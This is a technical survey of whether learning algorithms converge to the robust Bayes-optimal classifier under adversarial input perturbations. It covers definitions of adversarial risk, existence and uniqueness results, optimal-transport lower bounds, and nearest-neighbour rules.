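# Do learning algorithms converge to the robust Bayes-optimal classifier?

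## The question and the terms it needs

In statistical learning theory, a learning algorithm is consistent if the error of the classifiers it produces approaches the lowest possible error as the training sample grows. Robust consistency is the same property when an adversary may shift every test input by up to a fixed distance before the classifier labels it. The error under such attacks must then approach the lowest that any classifier can achieve. The classifier that achieves this minimum is the robust Bayes-optimal classifier, and it can differ considerably from the classifier with the lowest error on unaltered inputs.

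The question arises from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that an otherwise accurate classifier gets them wrong. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a slightly defaced stop sign that an autonomous vehicle mistakes for a yield sign. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that when the classes are far enough apart, nearest-neighbour rules converge to the robust optimum, but a histogram rule may not, even though its ordinary error converges to the minimum.

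### Learning from a sample

Each input x, such as an image or a row of medical measurements, comes with one of two labels, positive or negative. A fixed probability distribution generates these pairs of inputs and labels. The learning algorithm receives a training sample of n independent pairs and returns a classifier, which is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. The algorithm has no access to the distribution itself, and the standard theory makes no assumption about the distribution's shape.

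An input's label can be uncertain even for someone who knows the distribution. The regression function η(x) is the probability that an input x has the positive label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, then η = 0.6 at that height, and even the best guess is wrong 40% of the time.

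The ordinary error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair from the same distribution. The Bayes classifier, which predicts "positive" wherever η(x) is at least 1/2 and "negative" elsewhere, has the lowest ordinary error. That error, the Bayes risk, is the average over inputs of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Constructing the Bayes classifier requires knowing η, but a consistent algorithm's error converges to the Bayes risk as the training sample grows, even though the algorithm isn't given η.

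Not every sensible rule is consistent. Suppose every input is positive with probability 0.9, so that the Bayes classifier always answers "positive" and errs 10% of the time. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point, even when that label is one of the rare negatives, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf put its error at about 0.18 whatever the sample size n. A majority vote among the k nearest neighbours is consistent if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Charles Stone proved this for every distribution in 1977, and according to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, it was the first such result for any rule.

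### Error under attack

Now let an adversary who knows the classifier move each test input by up to r, the attack radius. The adversarial risk of a classifier f, in the form that Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use, is

R(f, r) = the probability that some x′ within distance r of x has f(x′) ≠ y,

where (x, y) is a random test pair. At r = 0 this is the ordinary error. Much of the work on nearest neighbours uses astuteness instead, A(f, r) = 1 − R(f, r), which is the share of test pairs for which f gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius r around x.

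To be correct at x, f must therefore give the right label both at x and at every point within distance r of it. Two inputs with different labels can both count as correct only if they are more than 2r apart, because otherwise their balls overlap and some point would need both labels. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of reasoning to define the best classifier under attack. The definition starts with a positive region and a negative region, more than 2r apart, that together capture as much correctly labelled probability as possible: the integral of η(x) over the positive region plus that of 1 − η(x) over the negative one. The robust Bayes-optimal classifier then gives each region's label to every point within r of that region.

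R\*(r) denotes the lowest adversarial risk at radius r. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general conditions that guarantee some classifier attains this risk. More than one classifier may attain it, so definitions of consistency compare risks rather than classifiers.

A more modest aim would be to keep the Bayes classifier as the target and ask only that a learner become as robust as the Bayes classifier is. Wang and colleagues took that route. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri objected that the Bayes classifier can be a very bad target, and they built a distribution to prove it. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let

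η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

(The printed formula has amplitude 1, which takes η below 0 and above 1. Changing the amplitude to 1/2 fixes this without affecting the argument.) The wave has period r/2, so the Bayes classifier alternates between positive and negative bands, each r/4 wide. If 2/r is a whole number, the interval holds only complete periods, and the classifier's error on untouched inputs is 1/2 − 1/π, or only about 0.18. But an adversary with radius r can reach a band of the other label from every x, so the classifier's astuteness is 0.

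A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere never changes its label and is right on half of all pairs, so its astuteness is 1/2. No other classifier does better here, because inputs within r of a label change don't count toward astuteness, and no placement of the changes gains enough elsewhere to make up for that loss.

The same example shows why a figure for "excess risk" needs a stated benchmark. Zhang and colleagues measure adversarial risk against the ordinary Bayes risk R\*(0), and they split the difference into two parts:

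R(f, r) − R\*(0) = [R(f, r) − R\*(r)] + [R\*(r) − R\*(0)].

Learning can reduce R(f, r) − R\*(r), the distance to the robust optimum, but not R\*(r) − R\*(0), the increase in optimal risk caused by the adversary. In the oscillating example that increase is 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, so even a perfect learner's robust risk would stay 0.32 above the Bayes risk however much data it had.

Some of the same researchers later questioned using a single fixed radius. Data can be crowded in one place and sparse in another, so a single value of r either lowers accuracy in the crowded places or gives less protection than it could in the sparse ones. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, proposed a different target, which matches the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur and gives every other point the label of the nearest point where data can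 occur. It loses no ordinary accuracy, and its protected regions are larger where the classes lie further apart. On the oscillating distribution, though, data can occur everywhere, so this target is the Bayes classifier, and each of its protected regions fits inside a single band. It addresses a different question from robustness to a given adversary of radius r.

### Robust consistency

With the target fixed, the full definition is as follows. A learning algorithm is robustly consistent at radius r if, for every distribution, every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size N such that for all n ≥ N, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training pairs,

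R(f̂, r) ≤ R\*(r) + ε,

where f̂ is the classifier that the algorithm returns.

The tolerance ε applies to one trained classifier f̂ and limits how far its adversarial risk on future inputs may lie above the optimum. The number δ limits the probability that the training sample is too misleading for f̂ to meet that tolerance. For example, ten points from two equally likely classes all come from the same class about 0.2% of the time, and no algorithm can learn a boundary from such a sample. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of samples of size N lead to a classifier whose adversarial risk is within one percentage point of the lowest possible. The confidence level 1 − δ therefore does not measure how sure the classifier is about any particular input.

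N is the sample size from which the guarantee holds. It usually grows as ε or δ shrinks, and the definition guarantees nothing for samples smaller than N. Error can rise at first as data is added. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2021) cites a distribution on an interval for which the nearest-neighbour rule has a lower expected error with one training point than with two.

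The phrase "for every distribution" matters because an algorithm can be consistent for one distribution by luck, without learning anything. An algorithm that ignores its sample and always returns the classifier "positive everywhere" is robustly consistent on the oscillating distribution, where that classifier is optimal, but it is useless on a distribution where most labels are negative. Results for a restricted family, such as distributions whose classes lie more than 2r apart, fall between consistency for one distribution and the full definition. Their value depends on how plausible the restriction is.

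Even when an algorithm is consistent for every distribution, N may depend on the distribution. A user who doesn't know the distribution then can't compute N, and so can't tell whether the sample is large enough. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees are stronger because N depends only on ε and δ, so the same N works for every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Nonuniform Learnability*, point out that only limited classes of classifiers are learnable in this sense.

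For ordinary error with no restriction on the classifier, no single N works for every distribution. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, report that no rule tends to the Bayes risk at a specified rate for all distributions. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) notes that the obstacle remains even if we consider only distributions that allow errorless classification. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses an intermediate requirement, in which the error must fall at one common rate, such as 1/n, for every distribution, but the constants in front of the rate may differ between distributions.

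### A slack in the radius

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved their results for a slightly easier property, which they call r-consistency. It adds one more quantity, a slack γ between 0 and r. For every distribution and every choice of ε, δ and γ there must be an N such that for all n ≥ N, with probability at least 1 − δ,

A(f̂, r − γ) ≥ A\*(r) − ε,

where A\*(r) = 1 − R\*(r) is the highest possible astuteness. The learned classifier faces the smaller radius r − γ, while the benchmark stays at r. Since a weaker adversary can only do less damage, every robustly consistent algorithm is r-consistent, but the converse can fail.

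Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri motivate the slack with an example in which two classes are exactly 2r apart. Negative inputs are at position 0 on a line, with 40% of the probability, and positive inputs are at 2r, with the other 60%. An adversary can move inputs from either class to the midpoint r, so no classifier protects both. The best choice is to protect the larger class, which gives A\*(r) = 0.6. Suppose a learner places its boundary at r + t, where t is a small error from the finite sample. If t is positive, however small, the adversary can move the positive inputs across the boundary, and the astuteness at radius r is only 0.4. A learner whose error shrinks to zero but stays positive therefore never reaches 0.6. At radius r − γ, both classes are safe once t is smaller than γ, and the astuteness is 1.

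A difference between two definitions matters only at this distance. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri let the adversary move an input by exactly r. Wang and colleagues count a classifier as robust at x if the nearest differently labelled point is at distance r or more. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a boundary at the exact midpoint protects both classes, so the optimum is 1, and an error of t in either direction leaves one class entirely unprotected.

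Slack is needed because probability can be concentrated at the edge of a class. If instead both classes are spread evenly over intervals whose nearest ends lie 2r apart, a boundary that is off by t leaves only the inputs within t of one end vulnerable. Their share goes to zero as t does, so robust consistency can hold without slack.

The slack also makes r-consistency easier to satisfy. In the example with two positions, the best astuteness at radius r − γ is 1, but r-consistency requires only 0.6, which the classifier "positive everywhere" achieves. The required astuteness is close to the best achievable at r − γ when the optimal risk changes smoothly with the radius. However, the optimal risk can jump as the radius changes or as the classes move. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes that an adversary of radius 1 can all bring to the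 same point, so the lowest adversarial risk is 2/3. If one class is moved further out so that the adversary can no longer bring it to that point, the lowest risk drops to 1/3, however small the move.

### Where a learner can fall short

The distance between a trained classifier and the robust optimum can have several causes, and more data removes only some of them. Most practical methods pick a classifier from a limited model class, such as linear rules or neural networks of a given size. They do so by minimising a surrogate loss, a function that a computer can minimise and that stands in for the count of errors. Adversarial training evaluates this loss at the worst input within r of each training point. Let f₁ be the classifier in the model class that exactly minimises this objective on the sample, f₂ the one that would minimise it on the whole distribution, and f₃ the one in the class with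 the lowest adversarial risk. If all three exist, then R(f̂, r) − R\*(r) is the sum of four differences:

| Gap | Difference | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | R(f̂, r) − R(f₁, r) | a better numerical search |
| Finite sample | R(f₁, r) − R(f₂, r) | more data |
| Surrogate loss | R(f₂, r) − R(f₃, r) | a different loss |
| Limited model class | R(f₃, r) − R\*(r) | a richer class |

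Reducing one gap can widen another. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe the best-known case, for ordinary error. A richer class comes closer to the optimum, but its best member is harder to find from a given sample, and a class that contains every function leads to overfitting and inconsistency. The choice of loss also depends on the class. A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if driving it to its minimum over all functions also drives the ordinary error to its minimum, but *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) stresses that this property is not relevant when the learner is limited to a restricted class.

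Different kinds of consistency theorem cover different gaps. The nearest-neighbour rule involves no surrogate and no numerical training, and a proof that it is robustly consistent compares its output with the best of all classifiers, so the proof covers every gap in the limit. A proof of consistency relative to a model class does not cover the model-class gap. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines a loss as adversarially consistent if every sequence of functions that drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the adversarial risk to its minimum. This property covers the surrogate gap over all functions, but it assumes that such a sequence has already been found.

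Proofs about exact minimisers leave out optimisation, which in adversarial training includes searching for the worst input around each training point. A neural network trained on a finite sample may have all four gaps at once, and its measured adversarial error also includes the unavoidable R\*(r). A high error alone therefore doesn't show that the learning method is inconsistent.

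## Does a robust Bayes-optimal classifier exist, and is it unique?

Robust consistency compares a trained classifier's adversarial risk at radius r with R\*(r), the infimum of that risk over all classifiers. This infimum is defined even if no classifier attains it, just as 1/x² has infimum 0 but never equals 0. A robust Bayes-optimal classifier exists only if some classifier's risk equals R\*(r). Whether one exists is a question about minimisation, which remains even when the distribution is known exactly and there is nothing to learn from a sample.

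### Why existence is not obvious

Without an adversary, anyone who knows η can write down the best classifier one input at a time, by choosing the more probable label at each x. To see why this fails under attack, let U be the set of inputs that a classifier labels positive and V the set that it labels negative. Write U(r) for U together with every point within distance r of it, and V(r) likewise. The classifier fails on a negative example at x whenever x is in U(r), and on a positive example at x whenever x is in V(r). Therefore

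R(f, r) = the integral of 1 − η(x) over U(r), plus the integral of η(x) over V(r),

where both integrals weight inputs by their probability.

At r = 0 the two sets don't overlap, so each input contributes only one of the two terms, and the best classifier picks the smaller. For r > 0 the enlarged sets overlap in a strip around the decision boundary. Inputs in the strip contribute both terms, which add up to 1, so every example there counts as an error whatever its true label. Whether x falls in the strip depends on the labels the classifier assigns to all the points within r of x. As Awasthi and colleagues point out, the risk therefore can't be minimised point by point.

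A more technical problem is that the integrals in the formula for R(f, r) may be undefined. Probability theory doesn't assign a probability to every set of points. It usually starts from the Borel sets, which we build from simple boxes by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that enlarging a Borel set can produce a set that is not Borel.

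One repair is to enlarge a set to include every point whose infimum distance from it is at most r. The enlarged set always has a probability, but this makes the adversary slightly too strong. For example, the point −r is at infimum distance r from the open interval (0, 1), so the enlarged set includes it, although every point of the interval is more than r away. Awasthi and colleagues instead allow a larger family, the universally measurable sets, and prove that enlarging a universally measurable set gives another one. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that the lowest adversarial risk is the same over this family as over the Borel sets, so the choice doesn't affect R\*(r).

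### The existence theorem

The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues applies when inputs are vectors of d real numbers and the adversary adds a vector of length at most r, measured in any norm. It also requires at least one of the two classes to put no probability on sets of zero volume, such as single points or, in the plane, curves. Under these conditions, some classifier attains R\*(r).

The proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach R\*(r) and extracts a limit. The enlarged regions are unions of balls of radius r, which limits how fine their detail can be. This rules out sequences of ever finer stripes, which may never converge. There is therefore a subsequence for which almost every point is, from some term on, always inside the enlarged positive region or always outside it. The exceptional points have zero volume, and the condition on the class ensures that they also have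 zero probability. Fatou's lemma, a standard inequality for limits of integrals, then shows that the limiting classifier's risk is no higher than R\*(r).

The theorem also implies that one optimal classifier has a positive region that is a union of balls of radius r, and that another has a negative region of that kind. Awasthi and colleagues call this property pseudo-certifiable robustness. It is weaker than actual robustness, because each point in such a region lies in a ball with a single label but is not necessarily at its centre.

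The extended version corrects the same researchers' NeurIPS 2021 paper. The original theorem lacked the condition on sets of zero volume and relied on a faulty definition of pseudo-certifiable robustness. The original paper also misstated when enlarged sets are measurable in general metric spaces, and its result covered only some norms.

The added condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Frank's example, each class has probability 1/2, with all negatives at the point −r and all positives at r. Both classes violate the condition, but classifying every point as positive attains the lowest possible risk, 1/2. Frank also cites a theorem that guarantees an optimal classifier for any pair of class distributions on vectors of real numbers. Awasthi and colleagues leave existence open for other kinds of attack, in which the adversary rotates an input or rescales its coordinates.

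### Two regions more than 2r apart

The minimisation is easier to picture using the two regions in Yang and colleagues' definition, one positive and one negative, which are more than 2r apart. Every classifier defines such a pair, made up of the inputs whose whole ball of radius r it labels positive and those whose whole ball it labels negative. Conversely, for every such pair, some classifier labels the whole ball positive around each input in the positive region and negative around each input in the negative region.

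Minimising the adversarial risk is therefore equivalent to choosing the two regions to contain as much correctly labelled probability as possible, and the maximum is 1 − R\*(r). Points further than r from both regions may take either label.

### Lower bounds from optimal transport

Any choice of two regions shows that a certain risk is achievable, but proving that no classifier does better requires a lower bound based on what the adversary can do. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives one by pairing positive inputs with negative inputs at most 2r away. The adversary can move both inputs in a pair to the same point, so any classifier gets at most one of them right. If positive examples with total probability m can be paired with negative examples of the same total probability, every classifier has an adversarial risk of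 at least m.

Finding the largest pairing is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Here a move of up to 2r costs 0 and a longer move costs 1. If the classes are equally likely and the lowest total cost is C, a share 1 − C of each class can be paired. Each class has half the total probability, so m = (1 − C)/2. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues says that this lower bound is exact:

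R\*(r) = (1 − C)/2.

For finitely many points, the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem about networks in which every link joins a point in one group to a point in another. In such a network, the largest number of links that share no points equals the smallest number of points whose removal breaks every link. If the links join points with opposite labels that are at most 2r apart, removing points until no link remains leaves two regions more than 2r apart.

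For example, if two equally likely classes are normally distributed on a line, with standard deviation 1 and means −2 and 2, the Bayes risk is about 2.3%. An adversary with r = 1 does best by shifting each class by 1 towards the other, which brings the means to −1 and 1. The lowest adversarial risk is then about 15.9%.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of the equality, and their 2022 paper extended it to classes with unequal probabilities. The later paper also treats the problem as a game. The adversary normally acts after seeing the classifier, but Pydi and Jog prove that it does just as well if it first chooses how to move each class and the learner then responds with the ordinary Bayes classifier for the moved data. R\*(r) is therefore the highest Bayes risk the adversary can create by moving inputs by at most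 r. It is also a lower bound on the robust risk of every neural network or other restricted model class, and both teams computed it for labelled image datasets.

With more than two classes, pairing can give a lower bound on the risk that is too loose. In the earlier example, where an adversary can bring three equally likely classes to the same point, the lowest risk is 2/3, but pairing only proves a bound of 1/2. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, therefore consider groups of any number of classes.

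They start from a known result for the count of errors. After an attack, each point has some probability mass from each class, and the largest of these masses is added up over all points. The best achievable accuracy is the smallest total that the adversary can produce by moving different classes onto the same points. Their paper derives similar formulas for convex losses, including cross-entropy, a common training loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Considering only small groups of classes takes less computation and still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be weaker.

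### An island of negatives

We can work through both approaches by hand in a small example. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], with a negative label between 0.4 and 0.5 and a positive label elsewhere. Since x determines the label, the Bayes risk is 0.

If a classifier switches from positive to negative at a point b near 0.4, the adversary can make it misclassify positives between b − r and 0.4 and negatives between 0.4 and b + r. These intervals have lengths 0.4 − b + r and b + r − 0.4, so their total length is 2r whenever b is within r of 0.4. If b is at a larger distance t from 0.4, the total rises to t + r. The same holds for the boundary near 0.5.

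Keeping the island therefore gives a robust error of 4r. Answering "positive" everywhere erases the island and gives a robust error of 0.1, because it misclassifies every negative and no positives. The two errors are equal at r = 0.025.

Pairing shows that no other classifier does better. For r up to 0.025, match each negative between 0.4 and 0.4 + 2r with the positive exactly 2r to its left, and each negative between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 with the positive exactly 2r to its right. The two groups of negatives don't overlap, so the paired probability is 4r. At r = 0.025 the pairs use up the whole island, and the same pairs remain available at any larger radius. Hence

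R\*(r) = 4r for r ≤ 0.025, and R\*(r) = 0.1 for r ≥ 0.025.

The lowest risk changes continuously with r, but at r = 0.025 the optimal classifier can switch from two boundaries to none.

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

At r = 0.01, the left boundary can lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.41 and the right one anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51. All these classifiers have the optimal adversarial risk of 0.04, but their ordinary errors differ. The error is 0 with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.50, and 0.02 with boundaries at 0.39 and 0.51.

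There are also many optimal classifiers at r = 0.03, but for a different reason. "Positive everywhere" has an adversarial risk of 0.1, and so does a classifier that predicts "negative" strictly between 0.43 and 0.47 and "positive" elsewhere. No positive example can be perturbed into that interval, so the change exposes no positives. It doesn't protect any negatives either, because the interval is too narrow to contain a ball of radius 0.03. It only cuts the ordinary error from 10% to 6%.

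Frank introduced a definition that separates these two situations. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if relabeling the points on which they disagree, in any way that gives a Borel set, always produces an optimal classifier. The robust Bayes-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

At r = 0.01, with the right-hand boundary fixed at 0.50, classifiers with left-hand boundaries at 0.39 and 0.41 disagree between those two points. If we fill that interval with very fine stripes of alternating predictions, the adversary can defeat practically all positives from 0.38 to 0.40 and all negatives from 0.40 to 0.42. The left end of the island then adds 0.04 to the risk instead of 0.02, so the striped classifier isn't optimal and uniqueness up to degeneracy fails. At r = 0.03, by contrast, any pattern between 0.43 and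 0.47 leaves the risk at 0.1.

Frank also gives a test that doesn't require comparing patterns. If the data have a density and r > 0, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy exactly when all optimal classifiers have the same probability of misclassifying a negative example under attack. At r = 0.01, moving the left boundary from 0.39 to 0.41 raises the probability of misclassifying a negative at that end from 0 to 0.02 and lowers the probability of misclassifying a positive by the same amount. For r > 0.025, classifying even one negative correctly under attack would make the risk at least 4r, which exceeds the 0.1 risk of erasing the island, so every optimal classifier misclassifies all the negatives under attack. The optimum on the island distribution is therefore unique up to degeneracy for r > 0.025 but not for 0 < r ≤ 0.025. At r = 0.025, keeping and erasing the island have the same risk.

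The boundary can move without changing the robust error because the two classes are equally dense on either side of the jump. Moving it slightly to the right makes some positives safe at one edge of the vulnerable strip and just as many negatives vulnerable at the other. In a similar example from Frank, the positives are three times as dense as the negatives. As long as keeping the island is worthwhile, the best boundary is then exactly r inside the island, so every positive is safe.

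*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states the same distinction in terms of attacks. The optimum is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no region of positive probability in which both classes are equally likely. At r = 0.03, the adversary can reach more positives than there are negatives, so it can move them to outnumber the negatives at every point. At r = 0.01, every optimal attack leaves a region where the classes are tied.

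Whether the optimum is unique at a given r depends on the distribution. Frank shows that for two equally likely normal distributions with the same variance, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy only while r is less than half the distance between the means. For larger r, labeling every point positive and labeling every point negative are both optimal. When x is uniform on [−1, 1] and η jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0, uniqueness fails at every r > 0, although the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. For another pair of densities, uniqueness fails only at r ≈ 0.22, where the optimal classifier goes from having one decision boundary to having none.

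In one dimension, for data with a density, Frank proved that every optimal classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose positive and negative intervals are all longer than 2r. No comparable general method exists for finding all the optimal classifiers in higher dimensions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* links uniqueness up to degeneracy to whether training with convex surrogate losses works.

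### Why consistency is a property of the risk

On the island distribution at r = 0.01, a learner could put its left boundary at 0.39 when the sample size n is even and at 0.41 when n is odd, with the right boundary always at 0.50. Its adversarial risk is optimal for every n, but its classifiers never converge, because consecutive ones disagree on 2% of inputs. A definition that required convergence to one particular optimal classifier would exclude this learner despite its optimal risk.

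Closeness to an optimal classifier also doesn't guarantee a low adversarial risk. Suppose we take any of the optimal classifiers at r = 0.01 and flip its label at every multiple of 0.01. A random input is one of these points with probability zero, so the two classifiers agree with probability 1 and have the same ordinary error. But every ball of radius 0.01 now contains points of both labels, so the adversarial risk is 1.

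The classifiers do converge in a weaker sense. Under the conditions of their existence theorem, Awasthi and colleagues show that any sequence of classifiers whose adversarial risk tends to R\*(r) has a subsequence with an optimal limit. The limit labels a point positive if infinitely many classifiers in the subsequence do. For the alternating learner, the limit over even sample sizes is the classifier with its left boundary at 0.39, and the limit over odd sample sizes is the one with its left boundary at 0.41.

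## Nearest-neighbour and kernel rules trained on the full sample

For ordinary consistency, the number k of neighbours in a majority vote may grow as slowly as we like. Convergence under attack is harder because an adversary needs only one misclassified point within reach, and such points barely affect the ordinary error if they are rare. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) notes that the classical results for nearest neighbours bound an error averaged over inputs, which is weaker than a bound that holds at every input simultaneously.

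Wang and colleagues measured a classifier's robustness at an input x by its robustness radius, the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Their benchmark was the robustness of the Bayes classifier, not R\*(r).

### A constant number of neighbours

Wang and colleagues proved that when k stays fixed as n grows, the robustness radius at x tends to 0 in probability wherever η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that η is continuous near x and that the inputs have a density.

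To prove this, we take any small distance ε and place m disjoint balls within ε of x. Once n is large enough, each ball very probably contains at least k training points, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it. No two centres then share a neighbour, so their votes are independent. If η is about 0.9 near x and k = 3, a centre's three neighbours are all negative with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Among 4,100 balls, this happens at least once with probability 98%. By the same argument, some other centre almost certainly has only positive neighbours.

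The classifier therefore assigns both labels to points within ε of x, so some of these points get a different label from x. The number of balls needed depends on k, η and the desired confidence but not on ε. A smaller ε only requires a larger sample.

In the earlier example where every input is positive with probability 0.9, the 1-nearest-neighbour rule's ordinary error stays near 0.18 as the sample grows, but its adversarial risk tends to 1 at every fixed r > 0. The classifier that labels every input positive has an adversarial risk of 0.1.

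Label noise causes the failure. Where η is exactly 0 or 1, neighbours from the same region must have the same label. Wang and colleagues showed that a constant k is then enough to protect an input if all points within a distance slightly greater than r have the same label with certainty.

### Letting k grow with the sample

For noisy labels, Wang and colleagues let k grow at least as fast as

√(dn log n + n log(1/δ)) / Δ,

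up to a constant factor. Here d is the number of input coordinates, and Δ is a label margin, the distance that η must keep from 1/2. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the rule then has a robustness radius of at least r at every x that meets the following condition. For each point within r of x, η must be on the same side of 1/2, by more than Δ, throughout a surrounding ball that holds a probability of slightly more than k/n.

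If Δ and k/n tend to zero and η is suitably continuous, these inputs come to fill the region where the Bayes classifier has robustness radius r, so the astuteness of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches that of the Bayes classifier.

The theorem works because, when k is large, the average label is close to its expected value in every ball of k training points at once. The adversary therefore cannot move x to a point with a misleading neighbourhood. But the required k is very large. With 2,000 images of 784 pixels each, √(dn log n) is about 3,450, which exceeds the number of images even before dividing by Δ.

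Wang and colleagues left open whether k has to be this large, but their proof supports a much smaller value. Among balls that contain k training points, the average label differs from its expected value by an amount of order √(d log n / k), which is below Δ once k is of order d log n / Δ². The larger value arises because the theorem places a condition on k/n that the underlying inequality places only on √(k/n). Since k/n is at most 1, the theorem's condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

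*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) gives the same dependence on k in a bound on the largest error of a nearest-neighbour estimate of η at any point. Label noise contributes a term of order √(log(S(n)/δ)/k), where S(n) is an upper bound on the number of different neighbour sets the sample can produce. For balls in d dimensions, that number grows only as a power of n, so its logarithm is of order d log n.

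### A robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule

Wang and colleagues considered √(dn log n) neighbours too many for practical use and designed a version of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule that first removes some training points. The user sets a separation r, a label margin Δ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm has four steps.

1. For each training point, average the labels (0 or 1) of its k nearest training points, with k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average is within Δ of 1/2, the point gets no confident label. Otherwise its confident label is the majority label.
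2. Mark a training point if its own label equals its confident label and every training point within r of it has that same confident label.
3. Keep the largest subset of the sample that includes all the marked points and in which points with opposite labels are more than r apart.
4. Classify each new input by the label of its nearest neighbour in this subset.

Step 3 would separate the labels even without the marked points. Wang and colleagues rejected that option because the largest separated subset is unstable even when n is large. The marks ensure that the subset includes the points whose labels the surrounding data support most clearly.

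The guarantee covers an input x if η is bounded away from 1/2 within distance r + τ of x and enough probability lies within τ of x for the sample to contain a marked point there. Wang and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the robustness radius at such an input is at least r − 2τ. But two kept points with opposite labels may be barely more than r apart, and the decision boundary runs midway between them, so by the triangle inequality their argument supports a radius of only about r/2 − τ. Protection out to a distance r therefore requires a separation of about 2r in step 3.

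The condition on η must also include some margin beyond Δ, because the algorithm compares an observed average with the threshold 1/2 + Δ. If the expected value of that average is barely above the threshold, the observed average will fall below it about half the time.

### The price of confidence and of a small margin

The formula for k makes it possible to compare the cost of a smaller δ with that of a smaller Δ. For n = 2,000 it gives:

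| Label margin Δ | k at δ = 0.1 | k at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 157 | 191 |
| 0.30 | 353 | 430 |
| 0.20 | 795 | 967 |
| 0.10 | 3,179 | 3,870 |

The required number of neighbours, k, grows slowly as the failure probability δ shrinks, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. At Δ = 0.45, reducing δ from one in ten to one in a hundred adds 34 neighbours, and reducing it to one in a million brings k to about 328.

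Because k is proportional to 1/Δ², a small label margin requires many neighbours. At Δ = 0.1, the formula gives a k larger than the number of training points. Keeping k to a tenth of the sample at this margin, with δ = 0.1, would take about 41,000 training points.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, allows a factor of 1/2 in place of 3. This reduces the number of neighbours from 3,179 to 530, which is still more than a quarter of the sample.

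Wang and colleagues used Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1 in their attack experiments. With this Δ, a training point gets a confident label only if more than 95% of its neighbours agree. Where a tenth of the labels are wrong, most points fail this test, even though the Bayes classifier is right 90% of the time there. Changing δ does not extend the guarantee to these points, because δ only controls the probability that the guarantee fails on a random sample.

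### Robustness regions that adapt to the data

In later work on adaptive robustness, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri determined how fast k has to grow. Their target, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier, extends the Bayes classifier's labels to points where no data can occur.

Each input x has its own region V(x), which replaces the ball of fixed radius. If η(x) > 1/2, V(x) contains the points that are closer to x than to any possible input with η ≤ 1/2. The definition for η(x) < 1/2 is symmetric, and if η(x) = 1/2, V(x) contains only x. For example, suppose positives occupy the interval from 0 to 1 and negatives the interval from 3 to 4. Then V(1) contains everything below 2, the midpoint between 1 and 3.

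Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that the neighbourhood-preserving classifier is astute on these regions exactly as often as the Bayes classifier is accurate. They also proved that no classifier with the same accuracy can protect strictly larger regions around every input. A classifier with that accuracy can protect larger regions around some inputs only by protecting smaller ones around others.

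Like r-consistency, this definition of convergence allows some slack. For a factor κ between 0 and 1, the smaller region V(x, κ) contains the points whose distance from x is less than κ times their distance from the nearest possible input on the other side. With κ = 1/2, the region around the input 1 in the example runs from −1 to 5/3.

Neighbourhood consistency is defined like robust consistency, with the same roles for ε, δ and N. For every distribution and every κ, the share of test pairs that the learned classifier labels correctly throughout V(x, κ) must eventually be at least the Bayes classifier's accuracy minus ε. The definition covers every distribution, but the proofs of convergence assume that η is continuous.

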